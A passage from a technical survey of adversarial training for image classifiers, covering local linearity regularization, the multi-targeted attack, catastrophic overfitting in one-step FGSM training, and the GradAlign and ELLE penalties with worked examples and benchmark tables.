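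In a one-pixel example, the pixel can change by any d between −0.1 and 0.1, and the loss is 0.2 + 3d + 10d². At d = 0, the loss is 0.2 and the slope is 3, so the slope term is at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The linearity error is 10d², which peaks at 0.1 at both ends of the range, so γ = 0.1. The bound on the change in loss is therefore 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The loss rises by exactly that much at d = 0.1, where it reaches 0.6, so the bound can't be any tighter here. In a two-class problem, the predicted label doesn't flip until the loss reaches 0.69, so no change within the radius flips it.

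The bound can also be very loose. For the sine-shaped loss, the slope term and γ are both 1.26, which gives a bound of about 2.5, but the loss never rises by more than 0.4. The downward bend cancels most of the rise predicted by the slope, yet the bound adds the size of the bend to the slope term instead of subtracting it.

Unlike the curvature theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, this proposition needs no quadratic approximation or second derivatives, and it covers the whole radius. Its weakness is that γ is the maximum linearity error over that radius, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. A search that misses the maximum underestimates γ, and the resulting bound is not guaranteed to hold.

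NeurIPS accepted *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* in 2019, though one reviewer called its proposition trivial and another asked why anyone should minimize an upper bound on the change in loss when PGD training minimizes the worst loss directly. There would be little reason to if PGD's search always found the worst loss. The argument for LLR depends on the search being limited to a few steps. On the sine-shaped loss, the linearity error grows steadily from the center to the edge, so one large step from almost any starting point finds the maximum error, while the same step jumps over the highest loss.

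### The LLR algorithm

LLR minimizes the ordinary loss plus two penalties,

L(x) + λ · g(δ*; x) + μ · | δ*·∇L(x) |

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearity error that the search has found, and λ and μ are fixed weights. For each batch of training images, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the loss and the input gradient at the unaltered images.
2. Choose a random starting perturbation within the radius. At δ = 0, the linearity error and its gradient are both zero, so a search from there would never move.
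3. Take several gradient steps that increase the linearity error, moving the perturbation back inside the radius whenever it leaves.
4. Compute both penalties at the final perturbation, add them to the loss and update the weights.

Apart from its sign, the gradient that guides LLR's search is ∇L(x + δ) − ∇L(x), the same difference that CURE penalizes. LLR follows this difference toward the point where the linear prediction is worst, whereas CURE measures it at one point chosen in advance. Both LLR penalties contain the input gradient, so the weight update requires double backpropagation, as in CURE.

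LLR is closer to adversarial training than its description suggests. If λ and μ are both 1, and the loss at δ* is above its linear prediction, which is above L(x), the three terms add up to L(x + δ*), the ordinary loss on a perturbed image. In the worked example, they are 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, the loss at d = 0.1. The two methods differ when the loss bends downward. Adversarial training would ignore such a point because its loss is low, but LLR penalizes it because the low loss could misdirect a gradient attack.

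Qin and colleagues chose the weights by trying many values. For CIFAR-10 they used λ = 4 and μ = 3, with a weight of 2 on the ordinary loss. For ImageNet at 4/255 they used λ = 3 and μ = 6, with a weight of 3 on the ordinary loss. They increased the training radius gradually from zero, over 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet.

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected to the slope penalty. The bound has to hold for whichever perturbation the attacker chooses, but LLR penalizes the slope only along δ*. For example, if the loss is 3a + 10b², where a and b are the changes to two pixels, the linearity error depends only on b. The search for δ* therefore never adjusts a, so both a and the slope penalty may stay close to zero. An attacker who moves a by 0.1 still raises the loss by 0.3. The reviewer thought that penalizing the length of the whole gradient would follow more naturally from the proposition.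 The slope penalty helps in practice, although networks trained on γ alone also become fairly robust.

The group replaced the network's ReLUs with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth function that approaches ReLU away from zero. LLR relies on the gradient at the original image, and in a ReLU network the derivative of that gradient with respect to the weights does not reflect how close the next linear region is.

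Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using averages over the current batch, so perturbed images would normally pass through a slightly different function from the original images. The group used the averages from the original images for both, so that g compares two values of the same function.

### The multi-targeted attack

An ordinary PGD attack increases a single loss, such as the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The multi-targeted attack instead runs a separate search for each wrong class, raising that class's logit relative to the correct one, and succeeds if any search changes the predicted label. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), some of whom also developed LLR, describe the attack in detail in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*.

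An example with one pixel and three classes, whose logits are all linear, shows why it helps to search separately for each wrong class. Moving the pixel to the right raises one wrong class's logit, but only moving it to the left raises the other's enough to change the label. The highest wrong logit minus the correct one therefore forms a V, and PGD fails whenever it starts on the right side and climbs. It succeeds 75% of the time with two random starts, while running one search per wrong class always succeeds.

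Linear logits are not enough to make PGD reliable, because the loss computed from them can still be nonlinear. LLR penalizes nonlinearity in the loss itself. Gowal and colleagues prove that if the logits are linear within the radius, running one search per wrong class (nine on CIFAR-10) finds the best possible attack. This method should therefore be especially reliable on the kind of network that LLR is supposed to produce.

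It also worked well on ordinary adversarially trained networks. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it found more adversarial examples with one random start per class than PGD did with hundreds of starts, and at full strength it lowered the network's accuracy to 44.0%. On a less linear network for classifying handwritten digits, PGD did slightly better with the same number of gradient steps.

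### Results on CIFAR-10

Qin and colleagues compared LLR with adversarial training, CURE and TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It minimizes the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus a weighted penalty on how much a perturbation within the radius can change the network's output. Qin's group trained a WideResNet-40-8 with softplus activations using each method and attacked all 10,000 test images at a radius of 8/255. The untargeted attack in the table is PGD with 200 steps and 20 random starts.

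| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the two weaker attacks, and LLR only under the multi-targeted attack. Between 20-step PGD and the multi-targeted attack, adversarial training loses 8.2 points and LLR loses 3.6. Qin and colleagues suggest that LLR loses less because its loss function is more linear, and that standard adversarial training may involve some gradient masking. But TRADES loses only 2.5 points without any linearity penalty, so a small drop isn't specific to LLR.

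LLR's lead over TRADES is also less secure than it looks in the table. Raising the weight on the TRADES penalty increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 44.7% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. A NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the TRADES networks in the LLR comparison had clean accuracies of 87% to 88%, whereas well-trained ones usually have 84% to 85%, and suspected that the LLR group had not tuned them for robustness. The group promised to publish the results for all the weights it had tried, but the reviewer remained skeptical.

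The network that Zhang and colleagues themselves released supports this doubt. It kept 52.58% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, 0.2 points below LLR. This is effectively a tie, because with 10,000 test images the sampling error of each figure is about half a point. The released network was wider but had 34 layers instead of 40. LLR therefore matched the best robustness of the time, with clean accuracy slightly above the released network's 84.9%.

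Softplus accounts for part of the improvement over older results. With ReLUs, adversarial training on the same architecture reached 46.89% under the multi-targeted attack, nearly three points less than with softplus. TRADES reached 50.84% with ReLUs and did not benefit from softplus.

The comparison also provides better evidence about CURE than its original paper did. On a smaller WideResNet-28-8, the group's version of CURE had 45.4% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, compared with 37.6% for the originally published version. This shows that CURE can work outside its original implementation, even though Ma and colleagues failed to reproduce it. Alhussein Fawzi co-wrote both papers, however, so the test was not fully independent. On the larger network, CURE was still 4.3 points behind adversarial training.

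### Results on ImageNet

The group trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet and attacked 1,000 test images. The comparison includes adversarial training and a denoising network, which is also adversarially trained but has extra layers that smooth its internal features. The last column gives the success rate of an attack that tries to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong label, so lower is better.

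| Radius and method | Clean | Untargeted attack | Forced-label success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255, denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255, LLR | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255, adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255, denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255, LLR | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

At 4/255, LLR is ahead by 7.3 points in robust accuracy and 3.5 in clean accuracy, and it reportedly trained five times faster. With 1,000 images, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap in robustness.

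However, the attack is weaker than the one used on CIFAR-10. The group left out the multi-targeted attack because searching all 1,000 classes could take several days even on 50 graphics processors. Gowal and colleagues later found that trying only the two most likely wrong classes was more effective than PGD on three ImageNet networks. In their tests at 16/255, the denoising network looked more robust than an ordinary ResNet-152 under PGD, but the two were about equal under the multi-targeted attack. Such a test could also widen or narrow LLR's lead.

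Adversarial training has also improved since. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 with three-step PGD and tested on 1,000 images. The best, a large transformer called Swin-L, has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-101, much closer in design to the network used for LLR, has 46.5% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The training recipes and attacks differ, but adversarial training on this type of network can clearly do better than the 39.7% that LLR beat.

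At 16/255, LLR has 13 points lower clean accuracy than adversarial training and is no more robust. Qin and colleagues suspect that the radius is too large to be meaningful. Their attack on a photograph of a bobsled erased the curb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background, so a person could see that the image had changed. The training schedule may also explain the result. Qin and colleagues report increasing the radius to 16/255 over 90 epochs but training for only 55. If both numbers are right and the increase was steady, training stopped at a radius of about 10/255.

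### When the inner search takes one step

Qin and colleagues also tested how short the search for the worst linearity error can be. They trained WideResNet-28-8 networks on CIFAR-10 using γ as the only penalty. With two search steps, the network had 90.5% clean accuracy and 44.5% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. With one step, it had 93.0% clean accuracy but only 1.6% under attack. Networks trained adversarially with one or two steps had 0.0% accuracy under the same attack.

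The one-step network's failure doesn't seem to come from the jaggedness that LLR was designed to prevent. In the group's plot of the loss around one test image, the surface was smooth for both LLR networks and jagged for both adversarially trained ones. But a smooth loss can still be steep enough for a small perturbation to change the label, and a plot of two directions out of 3,072 can easily miss the harmful ones. The high clean accuracy suggests that one step rarely found the worst departures from linearity, so the penalty had little effect on the network.

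## Keeping one-step adversarial training from collapsing: GradAlign

CURE and LLR train on unaltered images and rely on a penalty to make the network robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed their penalty, GradAlign, for the narrower purpose of keeping FGSM training from collapsing. They based it on their study of how this collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, happens.

### The course of a collapse

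They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255 and followed it on the test images for 30 epochs. Besides accuracy, they measured gradient alignment, the average over images and random perturbations of

cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

Here η changes each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. Gradient alignment is 1 if the gradient points the same way everywhere within the radius, and about 0 if the gradients at neighboring points are nearly perpendicular.

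For more than 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one attack step was almost as effective as many. Around epoch 23, the ratio rose above 1.05 within a single epoch.

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The FGSM and PGD perturbations, which had pointed in similar directions, also stopped doing so.

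Pan examined the same kind of collapse more closely by saving the weights every 25 to 100 batches. Most of the robustness disappeared within 75 batches, or about a fifth of an epoch. Across one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack had already dropped from 0.79 to 0.32. The single-step attack therefore diverged from PGD before robustness collapsed, as one would expect if a loss of linearity causes the collapse.

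### How a network comes to resist only its training attack

FGSM training measures the loss at one perturbed point per image. A network can lower that loss by becoming robust to every perturbation within the radius, which is hard, or by curving the loss surface so that the gradient step lands on a harmless point, as in the sine-shaped one-pixel example. Once FGSM images are harmless, the network is in effect training on clean images, which explains why clean accuracy goes up.

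Experiments on collapsed networks are consistent with this explanation. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tend to stop between the image and the edge of the radius, while those against a healthy network tend to end near the edge. A collapsed network can therefore withstand a full-size perturbation but fail under a smaller one, which *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) calls decision boundary distortion. A weak multi-step attack may also miss this vulnerability. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

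Oddly, the FGSM accuracy of 86.7% is higher than the 85.2% that networks trained this way averaged on clean images at the end of training. The attack seems to do no harm and may even help. One possible reason is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares collapsed networks to backdoored ones, which are networks trained to respond to a planted pattern, or trigger. It reports that collapsed networks have similar triggers, which differ from class to class.

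Why a network should take this route is less clear. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused collapses on purpose. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, a different one for each class, and trained with FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255, where the original images cause no collapse. The result depended on the strength of the pattern:

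- If it was much weaker than the attack, the network ignored it and trained as usual.
- If it was much stronger, the network became highly robust, because the attack could not hide the pattern.
- If the two were about equally strong, robust accuracy fell to zero.

In one run of the last kind, the network used both the pattern and the original image content until it collapsed around epoch 8, after which it used only the pattern. A network trained with PGD on the same images kept using both. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that collapse is a shortcut in which the network uses features that are easy to learn but not robust.

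Pan thinks the network drifts into collapse without the training loss driving it there. To test this, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by about three-quarters. However, Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which keeps the loss high even when the network is right and so may hide some of the reduction in loss from collapsing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did see the FGSM loss fall when a small network collapsed.

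Both explanations are compatible with a linearity penalty because, whatever causes the collapse, a network can resist FGSM and fail under PGD only if its loss is nonlinear within the perturbation radius.

### Why a random start postpones the collapse

Before GradAlign, the best-known remedy was to start the attack from a random point. In the version that Wong and colleagues proposed, FGSM-RS, each pixel value first changes by a random amount η between −ε and ε. The attack then takes one gradient step of size α and clips the result:

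δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + η)), −ε, +ε )

"Fast is better than free" recommended a step size of α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 at a perturbation radius of ε = 8/255. Combined with other ways to speed up training, the method produced a CIFAR-10 network with 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes.

They thought it worked because it makes the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, which puts the perturbation at or near a corner of the allowed region, so a network might learn to resist only perturbations like these. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD training and moving every final perturbation to a corner. The network never trained on a perturbation from the interior, but its robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the extra variety is evidently not essential.

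Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Suppose that the gradient pushes a pixel value upward. If the random start has already raised it, clipping stops it at ε. If the random start has lowered it a lot, one step may leave it well short of ε. Averaging the squared change over all possible starts gives their lemma, for d pixel values and α between 0 and 2ε:

average ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

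A plain FGSM perturbation has length √d · ε. For α = 1.25ε, the second square root is about 0.89ε, so at ε = 8/255 the typical change per pixel value is about 7.1/255. The table lists the lemma's values alongside the robust accuracies that Wong and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Starting point | Step size α | Typical change per pixel value | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
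| The image | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.0% |

With a step of 16/255, every perturbation ends at a corner despite the random start, and training collapses just as it does with plain FGSM.

The proof has a gap because it treats the random start as uniform and independent of the gradient's direction, although the gradient depends on the start. If the loss were lowest at the image, for example, the gradient would push every pixel value further from its original, and with α = ε each would end up changed by the full ε. The formula is accurate when the gradient's signs hardly change within the radius, as should be the case in a network that has not collapsed.

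Length matters because the error of the linear prediction grows roughly with the square of the length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reasoned that plain FGSM with a shorter step should therefore work as well as FGSM-RS. They trained with a step of 7/255 and no randomness, stopping each run before any collapse. Robust accuracy at 8/255 averaged 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for FGSM-RS and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step.

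With a shorter perturbation, training still collapses, but at a larger radius. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS raised the largest radius at which one-step training works from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Shortening the step further can prevent collapse at larger radii, but then the network trains against a weak attack. In *ZeroGrad* (2021), FGSM-RS with a reduced step avoided collapse at 16/255 but reached only 16.7% robust accuracy.

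Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained with stronger random noise and no clipping. Their perturbations were longer on average than those of FGSM-RS, but their networks did not collapse. The loss surface stayed about as smooth as with GradAlign, which fits the broader claim that one-step training works as long as the loss stays close to linear.

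### A single filter that breaks the attack

To see what makes a loss so nonlinear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network small enough to inspect, with one layer of four 3 × 3 filters followed by ReLUs and an output layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as the ResNet. Catastrophic overfitting therefore doesn't require a deep network or a huge number of weights.

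One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector. A basic Laplace filter multiplies each pixel by 4 and subtracts the four pixels next to it. On a patch of even brightness the result is zero, but if noise raises a pixel by 10/255 and lowers each of its four neighbors by the same amount, the result is 80/255. After the collapse, this filter and its output weights grew much larger while the others did not. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

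The ReLUs explain how a noise-sensitive filter misaligns the gradients. A patch of the image contributes to the input gradient only if the filter's output there is positive. On a clean image, this filter's output was mostly negative, so few patches contributed. Slight random noise turned nearly half of the outputs positive, so the gradient came from a very different set of patches. In a network with one filter and equal output weights, the alignment is

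(patches active at both points) / √( patches active at x · patches active at x + η )

If 4 patches are active on the clean image, 49 are active on the noisy one, and 2 are active on both, the alignment is 2/√(4 × 49) ≈ 0.14. An FGSM step computed at the clean image does not account for the 47 patches that are active only on the noisy image.

This also helps explain why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that in a very wide one-layer network with random weights, gradient alignment is at least 0.5, and close to 1 at small radii. Their ResNet-18 started with an alignment of 0.85. The network has to learn filters that ruin the alignment, and this takes time.

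The experiment shows that one filter can account for most of the lost linearity. The pair report the alignment recovered by removing it but not the robust accuracy, so we can't tell whether removing it also makes the network robust again. In deep networks they could not find particular filters responsible, so they chose a penalty that acts on gradient alignment directly.

### The GradAlign penalty

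GradAlign adds the misalignment to the ordinary FGSM training loss:

L(x + δ) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ]

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is a random perturbation within the radius, and λ is a fixed weight. For each batch, training works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient at the clean images and use its signs to make the FGSM examples, with the full step ε.
2. Choose a random point within the radius of each image and compute the input gradient there.
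3. Compute the cosine between the two gradients and subtract it from 1.
4. Add λ times the result to the loss on the FGSM examples and update the weights.

Like CURE and LLR, GradAlign needs double backpropagation for the last step, which makes it about three times slower than FGSM training. Unlike LLR, it doesn't search for the point where the linear approximation of the loss is worst.

The cosine ignores the size of the gradients. Suppose an image has two pixel values, and the gradient is (3, 4) at the image and (6, 8) at the random point. CURE would penalize the squared difference, which is 25. GradAlign gives a penalty of zero because the two gradients point in the same direction. This suits FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient and would take the same step at both points. But GradAlign does nothing to stop the loss from being steep, so training has to rely on the FGSM examples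 for that.

The weight λ has to grow with the radius. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. Some runs still collapse if λ is too small, and robustness slowly declines if it is too large. At 16/255, any value from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, so λ doesn't need precise tuning. They chose the weights using the test sets, so their reported results may be slightly too high.

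### Results on five datasets

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, with five random seeds for each method and no early stopping. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images using PGD-50-10, which takes 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | PGD-50-10, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD-50-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
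| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.02% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD-10 | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

At 8/255, GradAlign gains only 2.5 points over FGSM-RS, and two-step PGD training does slightly better than either. At 16/255, GradAlign is the only one-step method in the comparison that doesn't collapse, and it comes within 4.4 points of PGD-10. Stopping FGSM-RS before it collapses works less well, giving 22.2% at that radius. The collapsed networks have the highest clean accuracies in the table, so choosing a network by clean accuracy alone would select a collapsed one.

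GradAlign also held up in harsher conditions. Training for 200 epochs caused no collapse, and neither did a radius of 32/255. (At that radius clean accuracy was only 23%, so the network would be of no practical use.)

On SVHN, the penalty prevents collapse but leaves a larger gap. Clean accuracy with GradAlign was 92.4% at 8/255 and 88.5% at 12/255, slightly higher than with PGD-10 training. The table shows accuracy under PGD-50-10.

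| Training method | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.04% | 0.0% |
| FGSM-RS | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| PGD-10 | 52.1% | 38.3% |

Even with aligned gradients, one-step training evidently doesn't match the robustness of ten-step training. GradAlign is 10 percentage points behind PGD-10 at 8/255 and 14 behind at 12/255. Its 24.0% is only 5.5 points better than a classifier that always answers with the most common digit, which would be right 18.5% of the time under any attack.

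On ImageNet, the penalty brought no gain. The pair trained a ResNet-50 with each one-step method.

| Training method | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.1% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| FGSM-RS | 41.1% | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 41.4% | 30.5% | 20.3% |

Plain FGSM training did not collapse at any of these radii, so GradAlign had no collapse to prevent. Surprisingly, FGSM-RS collapsed at 6/255 after about three epochs, even though its perturbations should be shorter than those of plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledge that this contradicts their results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds, so the collapse could be due to chance.

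Later tests by another group support the main result. Pan and Yao retrained all of these methods at 8/255 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They averaged the weights over training and kept the version of each network that did best under PGD-10 on held-out images. This explains why plain FGSM's accuracy under 50-step PGD, the measure they report, is well above zero.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
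|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.5% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| FGSM-RS | 48.3% | 27.3% | 22.9% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 52.9% | 30.9% | 24.3% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.2% | 31.9% | 26.2% |

GradAlign was within two points of PGD training on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, its standard deviation between seeds was 0.3 points, compared with 5.3 for FGSM-RS.

### Three penalties added to FGSM training

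If FGSM training collapses because the loss is curved, other penalties on the input gradient should also prevent collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added two such penalties to FGSM training on CIFAR-10, one at a time, and tuned each penalty's weight separately for each radius. The first was CURE's squared difference between the gradients at the image and at the FGSM point. The second was the squared length of the input gradient, which penalizes slope rather than curvature. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10, with the standard deviation over five seeds.

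| Penalty added to FGSM | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 46.69% ± 1.27 | 13.64% ± 11.2 |
| CURE | 47.25% ± 0.21 | 25.38% ± 0.29 |
| GradAlign | 47.58% ± 0.24 | 28.88% ± 0.70 |

At 8/255, all three prevent collapse, even the penalty on slope, and the differences between them are too small to matter. A result in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) may help explain why penalizing slope is enough. When models were trained on separate groups of images with larger and larger steps, training collapsed first on the groups with large input gradients. Shrinking the gradients could therefore remove some of the risk.

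At 16/255, the gradient-norm penalty becomes unreliable, while CURE and GradAlign both work in every run. GradAlign's robust accuracy is 3.5 points higher than CURE's, but its clean accuracy is 3.9 points lower (58.5% versus 62.4%). Part of its lead may therefore come from trading clean accuracy for robustness.

The pair attribute GradAlign's lead over CURE to the cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of the gradients. The choice of the second point doesn't seem to be the reason, because GradAlign worked about as well when they replaced the random point with the FGSM point. CURE's dependence on gradient size also makes its regularization weight harder to set. Its best weight rose from 700 at 8/255 to 20,000 at 16/255, while GradAlign's rose from 0.2 to 2.

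The CURE result is also the best evidence here for using a penalty to support adversarial training. A ResNet-18 trained with CURE alone had 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Combined with FGSM training, CURE gave 47.25% under a stronger attack. The two networks had different training recipes, so the FGSM examples may not account for all of the 11-point difference. GradAlign depends on FGSM examples even more, since it made the network hardly any more robust without them.

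## Linearity penalties that avoid differentiating twice

The input gradients in GradAlign's penalty make FGSM training about three times slower, which cancels much of the time saved by taking a single attack step. Several later methods are designed to get the same effect as the penalty using only the losses or outputs from a forward pass.

### Why GradAlign is slow

To compute an input gradient, the training software runs the network forward, stores the intermediate values, and works backward through them. In FGSM training, the weight update treats the resulting perturbation as fixed. With a penalty on the gradient, the update depends on how the gradient changes with each weight, so the software also has to store the intermediate values of the backward pass and then work backward through both passes. GradAlign requires this for two gradients per image.

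In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. Training took 5.06 minutes with FGSM and 15.89 minutes with GradAlign.

One could instead estimate the gradients from loss values. Changing one pixel value at a time takes 3,073 forward passes per gradient, or 6,146 per image for GradAlign's two gradients. A much faster estimate multiplies one random direction by the rate at which the loss changes along it. But GradAlign's cosine does not depend on vector length, so only the sign of that rate matters. A tiny change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so the penalty's derivative would be zero nearly everywhere and training could not reduce the penalty.

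### ELLE compares three losses on a line

The group's own penalty, efficient local linearity enforcement (ELLE), contains no gradients. If a loss is linear, its value at a point between two others is the corresponding mixture of their losses. For each training image, ELLE draws two random points x_a and x_b within the perturbation radius and a random number a between 0 and 1. It then mixes the points,

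x_c = (1 − a)·x_a + a·x_b

and penalizes the squared gap between the loss at the mixture and the mixture of the losses:

E = [ L(x_c) − (1 − a)·L(x_a) − a·L(x_b) ]²

Training minimizes L(x + δ) + λE, where δ is the ordinary FGSM perturbation with the full step.

For a quadratic loss, the gap measures curvature exactly. Let v = x_b − x_a, and let s run from 0 at x_a to 1 at x_b. Along this line,

L(x_a + s·v) = L(x_a) + m·s + ½k·s²

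where m is the slope at x_a and k = vᵀHv. The loss at the mixture is the value at s = a, which is L(x_a) + m·a + ½k·a². The mixture of the two end losses is L(x_a) + m·a + ½k·a. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant and the slope:

gap = ½k·(a² − a) = −½·a(1 − a)·k

Since k is the curvature along the line times the squared distance between the points, the size of the gap is a(1 − a)|k|/2. As in CURE, squaring the gap penalizes bending in either direction.

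The one-pixel loss 0.2 + 3d + 10d² has a curvature of 20. It equals 0 at d = −0.1 and 0.6 at d = 0.1, for an average of 0.3, while the loss at the midpoint, d = 0, is 0.2. The gap is 0.1, which matches the formula's ½ × ¼ × 20 × 0.2² = 0.1.

For other smooth losses, Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that the formula holds up to an error that grows with the cube of the distance. The formula doesn't apply to ReLU networks, but their gap still reflects changes of slope between the points, as CURE's finite difference does. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the Euclidean distance between two random points is typically about 1.4, compared with 1.74 for a full FGSM step.

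The loss curves little along most random lines, as it does along the random directions that CURE avoids, so the gap is small. In the group's runs at 8/255, E was around 0.0001, and λ had to be in the thousands. On CIFAR-10, ELLE collapsed with λ at 100 or 1,000, while a λ of 100,000 prevented collapse but lowered robust accuracy at small radii. The group recommends a λ of 4,000 to 20,000 for all datasets and radii. A single range may work partly because, at a fixed curvature, doubling the radius already makes E sixteen times larger.

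Teymourian and colleagues, whose competing method changes the attack step, set ELLE's λ to 1,000 in all their experiments, citing the original recommendations and the risk of numerical overflow at high values. Their results may understate ELLE's performance, since it collapsed at that setting in the original search.

ELLE needs three extra forward passes per image, and the weight update backpropagates through them as usual. Training took 6.29 minutes, about a quarter longer than FGSM. This increase is surprisingly small for three more images, probably because a graphics processor handles them efficiently in parallel. The extra images also take up memory, which the group names as the method's main limitation. Using the FGSM image as one of the two end points saves a pass and also prevented collapse. However, that version checks only lines that meet at one point, and a loss can be straight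 along all of them without being linear, like a cone around its tip.

### An adaptive weight

During the first 15 epochs of a run at 8/255, the loss's departure from linearity, E, was about ten times lower with ELLE than with plain FGSM. The FGSM network had not collapsed at that stage, so ELLE was making the loss more linear than necessary.

The adaptive version, ELLE-A, starts with λ at zero and records E at every training step. If a new value is more than two standard deviations above the mean of all earlier ones, λ jumps to its maximum. Otherwise it shrinks by 1% per step, which halves it about every 69 steps. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adaptive version raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.8% to 44.3%. λ jumped more often at larger radii, where one-step training is more likely to collapse.

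### Large radii and long training

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks for 30 epochs at radii up to 26/255, with three seeds per setting. They also tested N-FGSM, a method from de Jorge and colleagues that uses stronger noise and no clipping. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 26/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 26/255 |
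|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 44.66 | 17.46 | 10.00 | 13.67 | 1.00 |
| N-FGSM | 44.81 | 20.59 | 10.96 | 21.45 | 1.17 |
| ELLE | 42.78 | 18.28 | 11.71 | 20.01 | 3.64 |
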